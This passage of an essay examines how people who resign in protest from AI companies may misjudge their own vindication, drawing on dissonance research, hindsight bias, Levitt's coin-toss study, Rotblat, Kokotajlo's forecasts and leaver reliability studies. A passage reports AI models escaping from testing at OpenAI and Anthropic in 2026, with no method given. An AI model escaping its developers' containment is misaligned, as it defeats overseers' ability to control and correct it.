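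It isn't clear that dissonance caused even this. The students who argued for higher fees did feel more conflicted than the third group, as the theory predicts. But among those who wrote freely, the ones who felt most conflicted ended up less favourable to the increase, whereas the theory predicts they would be more favourable because they had the most discomfort to relieve. The students may simply have found their own arguments persuasive.

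Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones defended the theory, objecting that the students who got only instructions still felt moderately free, so they may have had nearly as much to justify as the others. Pauer and two colleagues also defended it. They reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued for higher fees, those who felt freer had changed their opinions more.

Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied in *When Replication Fails* that in nine earlier studies, participants with little choice had felt even freer than their own, and the researchers had still interpreted the results as support for the theory. They also pointed out that the reanalysis shows only a correlation. A student who strongly opposes higher fees might feel less free when writing in favour of them and also be harder to persuade.

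Sleegers and colleagues also argued that the earlier studies were too small. They listed about a hundred induced-compliance studies from more than fifty years, with an average of 17 people per group. A study needs about 86 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology, and none of the earlier ones had more than 70. The researchers do not think they have refuted cognitive dissonance, since they tested only one method of producing it. The objection about moderate freedom has some merit, because 4.4 is close to the middle of the scale. But if the effect disappears whenever people who are following instructions feel moderately free, it is too fragile for us to assume that it occurs in leavers.

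They also worry that nobody could prove the theory wrong, because it allows so many ways of relieving discomfort. For example, people who don't change their opinion may have decided instead that the matter was trivial. Critics of leavers can argue in the same way, and because their charge would fit whatever a leaver said, her words aren't evidence for it. If she condemns her old company, they can say she is justifying her decision, and if she speaks of it mildly, they can say she is playing down what she gave up.

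A later commentary, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, looked for the effect outside the laboratory. It cites studies of military conscription, in which compulsory service did not produce the favourable attitudes that induced compliance predicts. It also cites research that followed members of American student fraternities, in which harsher hazing did not lead to greater solidarity with the group. Conscription is a weak test, because people who had no choice should have little to justify. Students can leave a fraternity, so the hazing result is better evidence, and it gives some reason to doubt that people who endure more for a decision always become more attached to it.

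Induced compliance is a poor model of a protest resignation, because someone who resigns in protest is usually acting on her beliefs, not against them. But she too writes a one-sided essay. She may spend weeks collecting reasons to leave and putting them as persuasively as she can, and nobody asks her for reasons to stay. Vaidis and colleagues decided against a comparison group that argued for its own side, because earlier research suggested that arguing for a view one already holds can strengthen it. A leaver could check for this by writing down how dangerous she thinks the company is before she starts the letter, then comparing that with what she thinks when she finishes it.

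### Decisions that can't be reversed

People may also justify a decision more when they can't undo it. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, taught Harvard students to print their own photographs, then asked each to keep one of two prints and give up the other. Some could swap the prints during the next few days, while others knew their choice was final. A few days later, the preference for the kept print had grown more among students who couldn't swap. The difference remained, though only marginally significant, after the chance to swap had expired.

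The students in that study knew the rules before they chose, so those who couldn't swap may have chosen more carefully. In a second study, students picked one of two art posters and only then learned whether they could exchange it. Fifteen minutes later, students who had to keep their poster ranked it about 0.7 of a place higher than before, while those who could exchange it ranked it no higher. Chen and Risen's objection can't explain this difference, because both groups had made the same kind of choice and were assigned at random.

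Gilbert and Ebert also asked other students to predict how they would feel, and these students did not expect the rules to make a difference. When the researchers described both versions of the poster study to another group, most preferred the one that allowed an exchange, even though it seems to leave people less satisfied.

Each of the groups who lived with their choice had only 12 to 15 people, so these studies have the same weakness that Sleegers and colleagues found in the research on induced compliance. But later work supports the main result. *Reversible decisions* (2013) reports three further studies of why people are less satisfied when they can change their minds. A researcher who worked on the question explained in *Does the option to reverse a decision really make us happy?* (Leiden Psychology Blog) that being able to reverse a decision draws attention to the features of the alternatives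 that make people less satisfied with what they chose.

A resignation can be partly undone. An engineer with rare skills can usually find another job, as Jan Leike did at Anthropic. But she can't easily return to the company she has accused, and almost none of the American protesters in Weisband and Franck's count regained a comparable post. The public statement is probably the hardest part to undo. Jacob Coxon could probably get another job at an AI company, but he would have to explain what he had told a huge audience about the industry.

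If the results about prints and posters carry over, people who resign in protest should end up more content with their decision than people who leave quietly and could go back. They probably won't foresee this when they are deciding. Someone who dreads regretting a resignation for years may be overestimating how bad she will feel, so she has reason to worry less about regret. If she later feels certain she was right, that certainty should be discounted a little, since some of it may come from being unable to go back.

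### Levitt's coin tosses

Asking people who quit whether they are happier would not show whether quitting made them happier, because they may have had more savings than people who stayed, or a better job to go to. To deal with this problem, the economist Steven Levitt persuaded thousands of people to let a coin toss influence their decisions. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016) describes a website, launched in January 2013, where people who were struggling to decide chose a question, such as whether to quit a job or get a tattoo, and the site tossed a virtual coin. Heads generally meant making the change within two months, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least that long.

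The site produced 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, of which 2,186 were about quitting a job. Levitt emailed surveys after two months and again after six, asking people what they had done and how happy they were on a scale from 1 to 10. On important decisions, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, people who got heads were 11 percentage points more likely to have made the change than people who got tails.

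Since chance decided who got heads, the two groups should have been alike in everything else. Levitt could therefore use a formula called the Wald estimator:

effect of changing = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

Most people would have done the same thing whichever way the coin landed. If the toss affects happiness only through the decision, any difference in average happiness between the heads and tails groups must come from the minority whose decision depended on the toss. Dividing that difference by the minority's share of the sample gives the average effect on them. For important decisions at six months, Levitt's figures imply that people who got heads were about 0.241 points happier on average than those who got tails. The decision depended on the toss for 11.2 per cent of people, so the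 estimated effect of making the change is 0.241 ÷ 0.112, or about 2.15 points.

The table compares these estimates with the simple difference in happiness between people who changed and people who didn't. Levitt adjusted both sets of figures for age, income and similar characteristics. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from his standard errors.

| Decision and survey | Simple difference in happiness | Estimated effect of changing | Range |
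| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Important decisions, two months | 0.78 | 0.55 | −0.4 to 1.5 |
| Important decisions, six months | 1.01 | 2.15 | 0.9 to 3.4 |
| Quitting a job, two months | 1.64 | 0.91 | −2.6 to 4.4 |
| Quitting a job, six months | 1.89 | 5.20 | 0.7 to 9.7 |

On important decisions, people who made a change were about one point happier at six months, a large and statistically significant estimated effect. The estimated effect at two months was positive but not statistically significant.

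The figure of 5.20 for quitting a job is far too uncertain to take literally. Two people on a scale from 1 to 10 can't differ by more than nine points, so the top of the range in the table is impossible. Only 908 people who were deciding whether to quit answered the six-month survey, and the toss changed the chance of quitting by just 7 percentage points. If half of them got heads, the estimate depends on about 32 people who quit because of the coin. Statisticians also distrust this method when chance affects the decision so weakly, so even that wide range may be too narrow. The result is reasonable evidence that quitting made these people happier, but it gives very little indication of how much.

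### Whether to believe people who say they are happier

At two months, people who had made an important change were 0.78 points happier than the others, but Levitt could not show that the change was the reason. Early reports from people who have just resigned are therefore unreliable evidence that leaving made them happier. They may be happier because of whatever made it possible for them to leave.

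But the gap between 0.78 and 0.55 is well within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that people who changed were wrong about what had made them happier. The gap is clear only when Levitt pools every question, including diets and tattoos, which gives a simple difference of 0.45 at two months and an estimated effect of 0.04. By six months, the estimated effect of an important change was larger than the simple difference, so for those decisions there was no sign that the simple comparison had overstated the benefit of changing.

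Levitt also checked whether people were deceiving themselves about how happy they were. About 30 per cent of participants had named a friend or relative, who also answered surveys. Where both had answered, participants who had made a change rated themselves 0.47 points happier at two months than those who had not, while the difference in the ratings from friends and relatives was 0.38. At six months both differences were about 0.64. This is good evidence against gross exaggeration, although friends and relatives who have been told for months that things are going well may come to believe it.

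The coin toss can't remove self-justification from the estimated effect. More people made a change after heads than after tails, so if people who make a change all persuade themselves that they are happier, the heads group will report more happiness. Levitt acknowledges this, but he had too few ratings from friends to repeat the coin-toss analysis with them. Someone who quit because of a coin can blame the coin, though, so she may have had less to justify than a person who resigned on principle.

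Levitt found a clearer problem in who answered the surveys. Six months after tossing a coin on an important decision, people whose friends rated them happier than average were more likely to reply if they had made a change (83 per cent) than if they had not (68 per cent). Among less happy people, the figures were 68 and 64 per cent. Levitt thinks this inflated the simple difference in happiness between those who changed and those who did not by roughly 20 per cent at six months. Journalists who interview former employees probably face the same problem, because someone who is glad she left is more likely to agree to talk.

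Truly undecided people should do about equally well on average whichever way they go, but Levitt found that those who made an important change because of the coin toss were happier six months later. He concluded that people are too cautious about big decisions, a form of status quo bias. If he is right, employees who have agonised for a year about resigning may have waited too long for their own good. But his participants were mostly followers of the Freakonomics books and podcast who were willing to toss a coin over their future, and probably few of them were leaving in protest. Someone who publicly accuses her employer may lose friends and future jobs that an ordinary quitter keeps.

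### Being happier and having made a difference

Even a perfect measure of happiness would show only how leaving affected the person who left. Suppose an engineer resigns over a dangerous release, stops having the same argument every week and sleeps better. She would feel better whether the company delayed the release or shipped it on time. Someone else might force a delay by resigning and be miserable for years because her friends no longer speak to her.

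It is easy to confuse whether resigning made the leaver happier with whether it changed the company, because "Was it the right decision?" can mean either. A leaver who is happier can honestly say yes, and her colleagues may think she means that the company changed because she resigned. She may come to think so herself. If she then tells them to resign too, they should ask her what the company did differently after she left, and how she knows it wouldn't have done the same if she had stayed.

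## Memory, hindsight and the story of having been right

Someone who resigned in protest can come to tell a story of having been right without lying. When she says years later that she was right to go, she is relying on her memory of the decision and on what has happened since. Her memory may favour the option she chose, and once she knows how events turned out, she may think she saw them coming. If her warning was vague, she can also match it to almost any bad news about the company.

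### Remembering the options

In *Misremembrance of Options Past*, Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000) asked participants to choose between options with good and bad features, and later to say which features had belonged to which option. Participants credited the option they had chosen with more of the good features, including some it had never had, and sometimes gave the rejected option more of the bad ones. Someone who resigned and made the same mistake might remember her old employer's offer of more research time as something her new employer had promised.

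In *Memory Attributions for Choices*, Henkel and Mather (2007) falsely reminded some participants that they had chosen an option they had actually rejected. These participants' memories favoured the option they wrongly believed they had chosen. Paying more attention to an option's good features while choosing it can't explain this result, because they hadn't chosen that option. Chen and Risen's objection to older experiments on choice doesn't apply either, because the experimenters had planted the belief. Participants also remembered the features that favoured their supposed choice more vividly, so a leaver's sharply detailed memory of a meeting is weaker evidence than it seems.

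*Choice-Supportive Misremembering* (2017), a review, lists nine studies in which people misremembered the features of their options in ways that favoured their choice, and none that looked for this effect and failed to find it. Publication bias may partly explain the lack of negative results. According to the review, people do this more by attributing good features to the option they chose than by attributing bad features to the one they rejected. If the same is true of resignations, people who resign should misremember leaving as better than it was more than they misremember the company as worse than it was.

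### Knowing how it turned out

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told some readers nothing about the result and told others that one of the four had occurred. Readers who were told nothing gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. For a Gurkha victory, the corresponding figures were 21 and 38 per cent. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but knowing it still influenced their estimates.

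In a 2012 review, the psychologists Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs separated three parts of hindsight bias: misremembering one's earlier forecast, thinking the outcome was inevitable, and thinking one could have foreseen it. Someone who resigns in protest can do all three. Suppose she put the chance of a dangerous release at 40 per cent when she resigned, and the release then happened. If her memory shifted as much as the estimates of Fischhoff's readers, she would recall having thought it about 60 per cent likely, and so would remember expecting a release that she had only worried about.

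Fischhoff's readers showed hindsight bias about the Gurkha war even though they had no stake in it, so the bias isn't necessarily self-serving. It makes someone who resigned feel perceptive if the company later gets into trouble, but it should make her feel foolish if the company has three quiet years. It can also lead other people to unfairly judge those who stayed. After a scandal, the warning signs look obvious, so colleagues who weighed them reasonably at the time seem to have ignored them.

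### Warnings that fit almost anything

Suppose someone who resigns in protest writes only that her company "isn't ready for what is coming". Ten kinds of trouble, such as a leak, a lawsuit or a dangerous release, might seem to prove her right. If each has a 15 per cent chance of happening in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one that year is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent. Over three years it is above 99 per cent. If she had instead predicted that a specific one of the ten would happen within a year, her chance of being right would have been 15 per cent.

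The vague warning would therefore almost certainly seem to come true even if she had misjudged the company. People who resign often have good reasons to be vague, including confidentiality agreements, but they deserve less credit for a vague warning when something bad eventually happens.

### Joseph Rotblat's account

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, at the end of 1944. His best-known account of why he left is a 1985 essay, "Leaving the Bomb Project". By then the bombing of Hiroshima and the nuclear arms race had given him strong reason to think he had been right.

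Rotblat, a Pole who had been working in Britain, wrote in an essay that he had joined the work on the atomic bomb because he feared a German one. He had convinced himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Germany from using its own. In an interview reproduced in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he resigned as soon as he learned that the Germans had given up their project. In the essay, he also described a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

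Parts of Rotblat's account fit other evidence well. He left Los Alamos after less than a year, long before anyone had tested a bomb. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg that showed how far Germany was from having one, so the news could have reached him when he said it did. Groves testified in 1954 that he had seen Russia as the enemy almost from the day he took charge, which makes the remark at dinner plausible but doesn't confirm that he made it that evening.

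There is much less independent evidence of Rotblat's motive. He wrote that he had to hide his reasons from colleagues and agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had last seen in Poland in 1939. A document from 1944 that gave his family as the reason would therefore fit his account, but it would fit equally well if his family really was the main reason.

Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown argues that such personal matters were important. Rotblat's wife and relatives were trapped in occupied Poland, and he had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Brown notes that Rotblat himself first warned that he had left personal elements out of the story, but that "their exclusion does not mean that they are unimportant". Readers who retell it as a story of pure conscience simplify it more than he did.

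Security officers also suspected him of being a spy. The essay excerpted in *Rotblat* (2009) describes a thick dossier making that accusation. A critic might wonder whether the suspicion pushed him out, but by his own account he had already asked to leave.

Underwood (2013), in *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive*, reports that papers in Rotblat's archive are inconsistent with parts of his account, and considers how the contradictions could have arisen. An honest person could misremember events after forty years. Rotblat's account most resembles hindsight when he says in the interview that he could see "from the beginning" that his presence wasn't really justified. He stayed for most of a year, explaining that he couldn't rule out a German shortcut. He was probably less certain in early 1944 than he later remembered, but this hardly affects his claim that he left once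 the German threat had gone.

### When the prediction fails

Philip Tetlock, who also ran the accountability experiments described earlier, studied people who, unlike Rotblat, had to explain away forecasts that had gone wrong. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and asked many of them to look back at the results. They tended to remember giving what had happened a higher probability than they actually had. When a forecast failed, they usually had a reason why it shouldn't count against them. The table adapts his seven defences to a leaver who predicted a disaster that hasn't happened.

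| Defence | A leaver's version | What would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The conditions didn't hold | "I meant if they released it that spring, and they waited." | The condition, in what she wrote at the time |
| An outside shock intervened | "A new law stopped them." | Signs that the company was still heading for disaster |
| Almost right | "It very nearly happened." | Records of a near miss |
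| Only the timing was off | "It's still coming." | A new deadline, and a reason for the delay |
| Nobody can predict such things | "The world is too complicated." | The same modesty when she turns out to be right |
| The right mistake | "Better to warn too often than too rarely." | A comparison of the costs of the two errors |
| The unlikely happened | "I only said 80 per cent." | Other 80 per cent forecasts that came true about four times in five |

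Any of these defences can be true. An engineer who predicted an accident may really have seen the company come within minutes of one. Tetlock was suspicious because experts used the defences mostly when they had been wrong, and hardly anyone whose forecast came true volunteered that it had almost failed.

Critics often expect people who have given up a lot for a belief to hold it more fervently when events refute it. The idea comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They had secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue believers first. According to the book, the group had shown little interest in recruits beforehand. When neither the flood nor the saucers came, Martin announced that the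 group's light had saved the world, and the members eagerly began spreading the news. The case became a classic example of cognitive dissonance.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, concludes from Festinger's newly unsealed papers that the book's central claims are false and that the psychologists knew it. The group had recruited eagerly before the predicted date. Martin's follower Charles Laughead had sent an announcement to more than fifty editors and publishers. The book stated that apparently none of them had printed it, but a magazine called *Roundhouse* had done so in September. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a visiting cemetery salesman, which the psychologists counted as part of a period of little recruiting. They cited a similar talk with an air force sergeant on 18 December as proof of the group's increased effort. Kelly writes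 that Martin recanted and the group dissolved after the prophecy failed.

The psychologists had also influenced what they were observing. Members treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night when the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it, walked out and told Laughead that his own faith was weakening. Laughead, who had lost his job over the prophecy, replied that he had "cut every bridge" and couldn't risk doubting. Riecken then went back in and declared that his doubts had gone. Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and started writing. She produced the message that the world had been saved.

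In *When Prophecy Fails*, a news report on Kelly's paper, The Debrief noted that not everyone thinks he has overturned the decades of research that followed the book. His case against the book looks strong, because much of it comes from the psychologists' own notes. One reader, in an online discussion of *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, pointed out that if Kelly is right, Festinger's team is a better example of the theory than the cult, because it saw its own prediction fail and then campaigned successfully for the theory.

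Kelly also cites studies of other groups, including Jehovah's Witnesses, in which failed prophecies reduced recruiting. He argues that scholars have overestimated how often groups survive such failures because surviving groups are easier to find than ones that collapsed. Anyone trying to learn from people who resign in protest faces the same problem, since those whose predictions failed may stop talking about them, while those who can tell a story of having been right keep being invited to tell it.

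### Daniel Kokotajlo's dated forecasts

People who resign can avoid much of this by publishing dated forecasts and letting others score them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who broke publicly with OpenAI in 2024, has done this more thoroughly than almost anyone else. "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay he wrote in August 2021 before joining the company, describes the next five years of AI year by year.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), a forum post, scored 35 of its predictions.

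| Year forecast | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Just over half of the predictions were completely right, which is impressive for an essay written more than a year before ChatGPT came out. But the scoring was rough. The evaluator spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. People can disagree about whether even a dated prediction came true. The evaluator thought a prediction that hype would fade in 2024 was among the worst, while a commenter called it "completely on the money".

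In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who had just written a new scenario with Kokotajlo, said that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing exceptions. Kokotajlo was more modest when Collier (2026) interviewed him about the essay for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He agreed that he had overestimated how quickly chip factories would open. Of his forecast of a surge in AI propaganda he said, "I think I basically missed this." He added that the effect might be as big as he had predicted without anyone realising it, which sounds like one of Tetlock's defences, but he also said that it might be negligible and that he was probably wrong.

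The new scenario, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), described AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. By autumn 2025 a forum post, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), had called its early predictions "substantially vindicated" and put progress about a month behind schedule. The forecasters judged themselves more harshly in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, where Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress on measurable things was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They could have reported a higher figure by averaging individual predictions instead of categories, but thought that method gave too much weight to computing power. They later revised the figure to about 75 per cent.

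The latest results look very different. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. They used estimates from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expect that in 2027 AI will probably be able to replace a company's human researchers, unless companies deliberately slow down.

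The same post reports that even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given such a speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance in August. So the same evidence favoured their 2025 scenario and counted against their 2026 model. A forecaster who wanted only to be proved right could have mentioned the support for the scenario and left out the problem with the model. The scenario's main predictions concern 2027, so nobody can score them yet.

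Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed the 2021 essay's claims and concluded that the technical forecasts had held up but the political and cultural ones mostly hadn't. *AI 2027* shows a similar pattern so far, since it wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026. This matters for leavers because what a resignation achieves depends on how managers, journalists and politicians respond, and someone who is very good at predicting AI capabilities may have no special skill at predicting those responses.

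### Real danger, bad conduct and useful exits

Vindication stories usually combine the claims that the danger was real, that the company behaved badly, and that resigning helped. Later events may support one of these claims but provide little evidence for or against the others.

After AI models escaped from testing at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, Jan Leike's admirers could easily present the OpenAI escape as proof that he had been right to leave the company over safety two years earlier. The escape is good evidence that advanced models can do dangerous things their developers didn't intend, and some evidence about OpenAI's conduct, since careless companies should have more escapes than careful ones. But models also escaped at Anthropic, where Leike had gone to work, so an escape alone can't show that OpenAI was the worse of the two. To judge their conduct, an outsider would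 need to know what precautions each company had taken and whether managers had ignored warnings.

The escape does not support the claim that Leike's resignation made OpenAI safer, and if anything it counts slightly against it. Suppose 1,000 engineers each resign from a different company because they think its test environments are weak. At 500 companies the engineer is mistaken and the environments are sound. At 100 they are weak and the resignation gets them fixed, and at the other 400 they stay weak. The chance of an escape in the next year is 30 per cent where the environments are still weak and 2 per cent elsewhere. There would then be 10 escapes at the sound companies, 2 at the repaired ones and 120 at the rest.

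Of the 132 engineers whose companies had an escape, 122 were right about the danger, so an escape raises the chance that an engineer was right from 50 to 92 per cent. But only 2 of the 132 got the problem fixed by resigning, so an escape lowers the chance that a resignation led to a fix from 10 to 1.5 per cent. Most of the engineers who did the most good are in the other group, whose companies had no escape and who have no dramatic story to tell.

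A resignation can help in ways this example leaves out. For instance, an earlier warning might make legislators act faster once an escape happens. Evidence for that would have to come from the legislators' decisions, not from the escape.

Leaving OpenAI probably made it possible for Kokotajlo to publish *AI 2027*, whether or not its forecasts come true. Astral Codex Ten reports that the company limited what he could say publicly about the future, and that the sequel he had promised to his 2021 essay never appeared while he worked there. He published that sequel as *AI 2027* a year after he left.

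## How far a leaver's account can be trusted

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign away the right to criticise it. He refused, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his wealth. Many other former employees had signed and said nothing. People who judge a company by what its former staff say in public are therefore hearing from a small and unusual group.

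### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported the terms of OpenAI's agreement with departing employees in May 2024, just after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left. She wrote that it forbade them from ever criticising OpenAI, or even admitting that the agreement existed (quoted on the software developer Willison's blog, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then spoke, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

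Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reports Altman's reply that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him saying this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running OpenAI. Vox then published documents with his signature that gave the company broad power over former employees' equity, though he may have signed them without reading them closely. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May OpenAI told former staff it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

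A threat can silence people even if nobody carries it out, so Altman's first point doesn't show that the terms had no effect. Because the terms were also secret, an outsider could easily have mistaken the silence for contentment. According to the forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the company had kept hundreds of former employees from criticising it, and most other people, including many current employees, didn't know about it.

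The post compares the problem to secret government demands for customer data. Some internet companies published a notice saying they had never received one. If they later did, they could remove the notice and let readers draw their own conclusions. Similarly, if former employees who are free to criticise the company say so, the silence of the rest becomes easier to interpret.

US law now protects some disclosures, but it doesn't give former employees a general right to attack a company in a newspaper. Since 2011, the Securities and Exchange Commission has barred companies from using agreements to stop people reporting possible breaches of securities law to it. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, developers of the most advanced AI models may not use contracts to stop staff who manage the most serious safety risks from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities or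 to managers.

People who leave a company mostly depend on its promises not to stop them from speaking openly. In October 2024 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton both criticised the company after leaving in 2026. But a company can withdraw such a promise, as Anthropic did with another commitment in the same policy.

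### Leavers nobody hears from

Most people who leave an organisation would have little to tell a journalist even if they were free to talk. The longest-running research on how far to trust leavers' accounts concerns new religious movements, which critics call cults. Sociologists have argued about it since the 1970s. Chryssides notes in *Moving Out* that hostile former members tend to get the most attention from the media and anti-cult campaigners, although they are only one of several types of former member.

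In 1998 the sociologist David Bromley argued that the role a leaver takes up depends partly on the standing of the group. A respected organisation, such as the Catholic Church, can usually negotiate the departure, and the leaver, whom Bromley calls a "defector", accepts that he failed to meet its standards. A group that most of society thinks dangerous has much less control over the story, and its opponents are ready to welcome anyone who leaves. Bromley reserves "apostate" for a leaver who goes over completely to those opponents and tells a story of capture and escape. He puts whistleblowers in a separate category.

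Introvigne (1999), in *Defectors, Ordinary Leavetakers and Apostates*, left out whistleblowers and added the ordinary leaver, who loses interest, has mixed feelings and moves on. He tried to count each type among people who had left the French branch of New Acropolis, a controversial group that describes itself as a school of philosophy. Its records listed 530 core members who had stopped paying their fees between 1986 and 1997. He sent all of them a questionnaire, but 236 came back undelivered, and 120 people replied.

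When asked for their main reason for leaving, 65 per cent chose the answer that the experience had been interesting but had lasted long enough. Introvigne classed 86 of the 120 as ordinary leavers, 20 as defectors, who regretted leaving, and only 14 as apostates, who called the group a dangerous cult, accused it of brainwashing or made similar charges.

If all 14 apostates and one in 20 of the other 106 gave interviews, a journalist would hear from about 19 people. Nearly three-quarters of them would be hostile, although only 12 per cent of those who replied were hostile.

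The figure of 12 per cent for apostates may be too low. Introvigne runs a research centre that French anti-cult campaigners accuse of defending cults, and New Acropolis had agreed to the survey, so angry former members may not have returned the questionnaire. He answered that apostates are usually keen to be heard. Even if the true share were twice as high, most leavers would still have had no dramatic story to tell. Most people who leave AI companies probably don't have one either, since people leave them every week for better pay or a shorter commute.

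### How the way out shapes the story

In the 1970s, some American and Canadian parents hired "deprogrammers" to take their adult children out of religious groups, often by force, and argue them out of their beliefs. Linda Epstein, a 19-year-old Hare Krishna devotee in Toronto, spent three nights with a team of them in 1975. She then signed a prepared statement saying she would have killed her parents if the movement's leaders had ordered it. In it, she also asked the authorities to remove her if she ever went back, whatever she might say at the time. She rejoined that December and said she had signed under duress.

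In *Reconstructing the “Cult” Experience* (1986), Lewis surveyed 154 former members of controversial movements and found that those with more exposure to the anti-cult movement held much more negative views of their old group. Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left three such movements voluntarily. Two-thirds said they were wiser for the experience, and only 9 per cent said the group had duped or brainwashed them.

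In Introvigne's survey, ten people said that an anti-cult organisation had influenced their decision to leave. Nine of the ten called New Acropolis a dangerous cult, and eight accused it of brainwashing. Nobody else in the sample accused it of brainwashing.

This could mean that campaigners taught former members what to say. But as Introvigne acknowledges, people who already thought badly of the group may have been more likely to seek the campaigners out, and the people a group has treated worst have the most reason to do so. Ten people are also far too few to settle the matter.

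A researcher who leaves an AI company can go through a milder version of this. If she joins a campaigning organisation, she may adopt her new colleagues' vocabulary and start to describe what she once called an ordinary argument about deadlines as part of a reckless race. The new description may also be right, since her old colleagues' vocabulary may have led her to understate the recklessness at the time.

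### The case for listening to former members

Some sociologists concluded that nobody should rely on apostates at all. In *Apostates and New Religious Movements*, a booklet the Church of Scientology published in 1994, Wilson argued that an apostate needs to vindicate himself by explaining both why he joined and why he now condemns what he joined. Wilson, among the most respected scholars in the field, thought that neither researchers nor courts could readily treat such a person as a reliable witness.

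This rule protects any group that mistreats its members. Current members may be loyal or afraid, and if leaving also disqualifies a witness, nobody with first-hand knowledge is left to testify. David Miscavige, Scientology's leader, invoked the rule when he complained to Britain's press regulator that a newspaper had relied on "disaffected former members". In *On the term "apostate"*, a critic with long experience of New Acropolis objected to Introvigne's work, comparing reliance on current members to learning about life in a car factory from Fiat's advertisements.

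Bromley and two colleagues wrote in 1979 that it was "not of importance" whether apostates' stories were true. That is defensible in a study of how such stories affect public opinion, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what happened inside the group.

Former members' accounts vary widely in accuracy. *Awful Disclosures*, an 1836 book about life in a Montreal convent, was fiction passed off as a former nun's memoir. Ann-Eliza Young, who divorced the Mormon leader Brigham Young, had a strong motive to discredit him. But her 1875 memoir held him responsible for a migration in which at least 220 people died while hauling handcarts to Utah, and a modern historian of the disaster also holds him responsible.

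Benjamin Zablocki tested former members more systematically in the 1990s. He compared 105 of them with 176 people who still believed, and found that the former members' answers were no less consistent. This is evidence against the idea that leavers make things up, but it doesn't show that their accounts were right, since people can repeat the same mistake consistently.

In a 1995 custody case about a child in the Children of God, a movement later called The Family, the English judge Alan Ward had to decide whom to believe. One former member testified that her stepfather had abused her repeatedly and that the founder's writings had led her to accept it. Ward thought that she was very angry, was campaigning against the group to ease her conscience, and painted it as black as she could. Yet he concluded that "even stripping away layers of blackness, the picture still remains black." He thought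 that another former member exaggerated and that a witness on the other side took too rosy a view of life.

Anti-cult campaigners supplied many of the documents in the case, and hardly anyone disputed that these were genuine. So campaigners who may bias a leaver's account can also preserve the evidence that confirms it.

### Would they do it again?

Whistleblowers face a similar suspicion, and researchers have surveyed them far more often than people who resign in protest. The results depend heavily on how the researchers found the whistleblowers.

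The Ethics Resource Center surveyed US workers in general. In 2011, 45 per cent had seen misconduct and 65 per cent of those had reported it, according to CFA Institute's *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers*. Of those who reported it, 22 per cent said they had suffered retaliation. The figure in 2013 was 21 per cent, according to the law firm Mahany & Ertl. Of the people who had suffered retaliation, 85 per cent said they would report misconduct in future, compared with 95 per cent of the others.

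Marcia Miceli and a colleague found much less retaliation when they surveyed 490 internal auditors who had reported misconduct. About 8 per cent said they had suffered for it, according to *Whistle-blowers face retaliation*. Reporting misconduct is part of an auditor's job, so managers may find it harder to punish.

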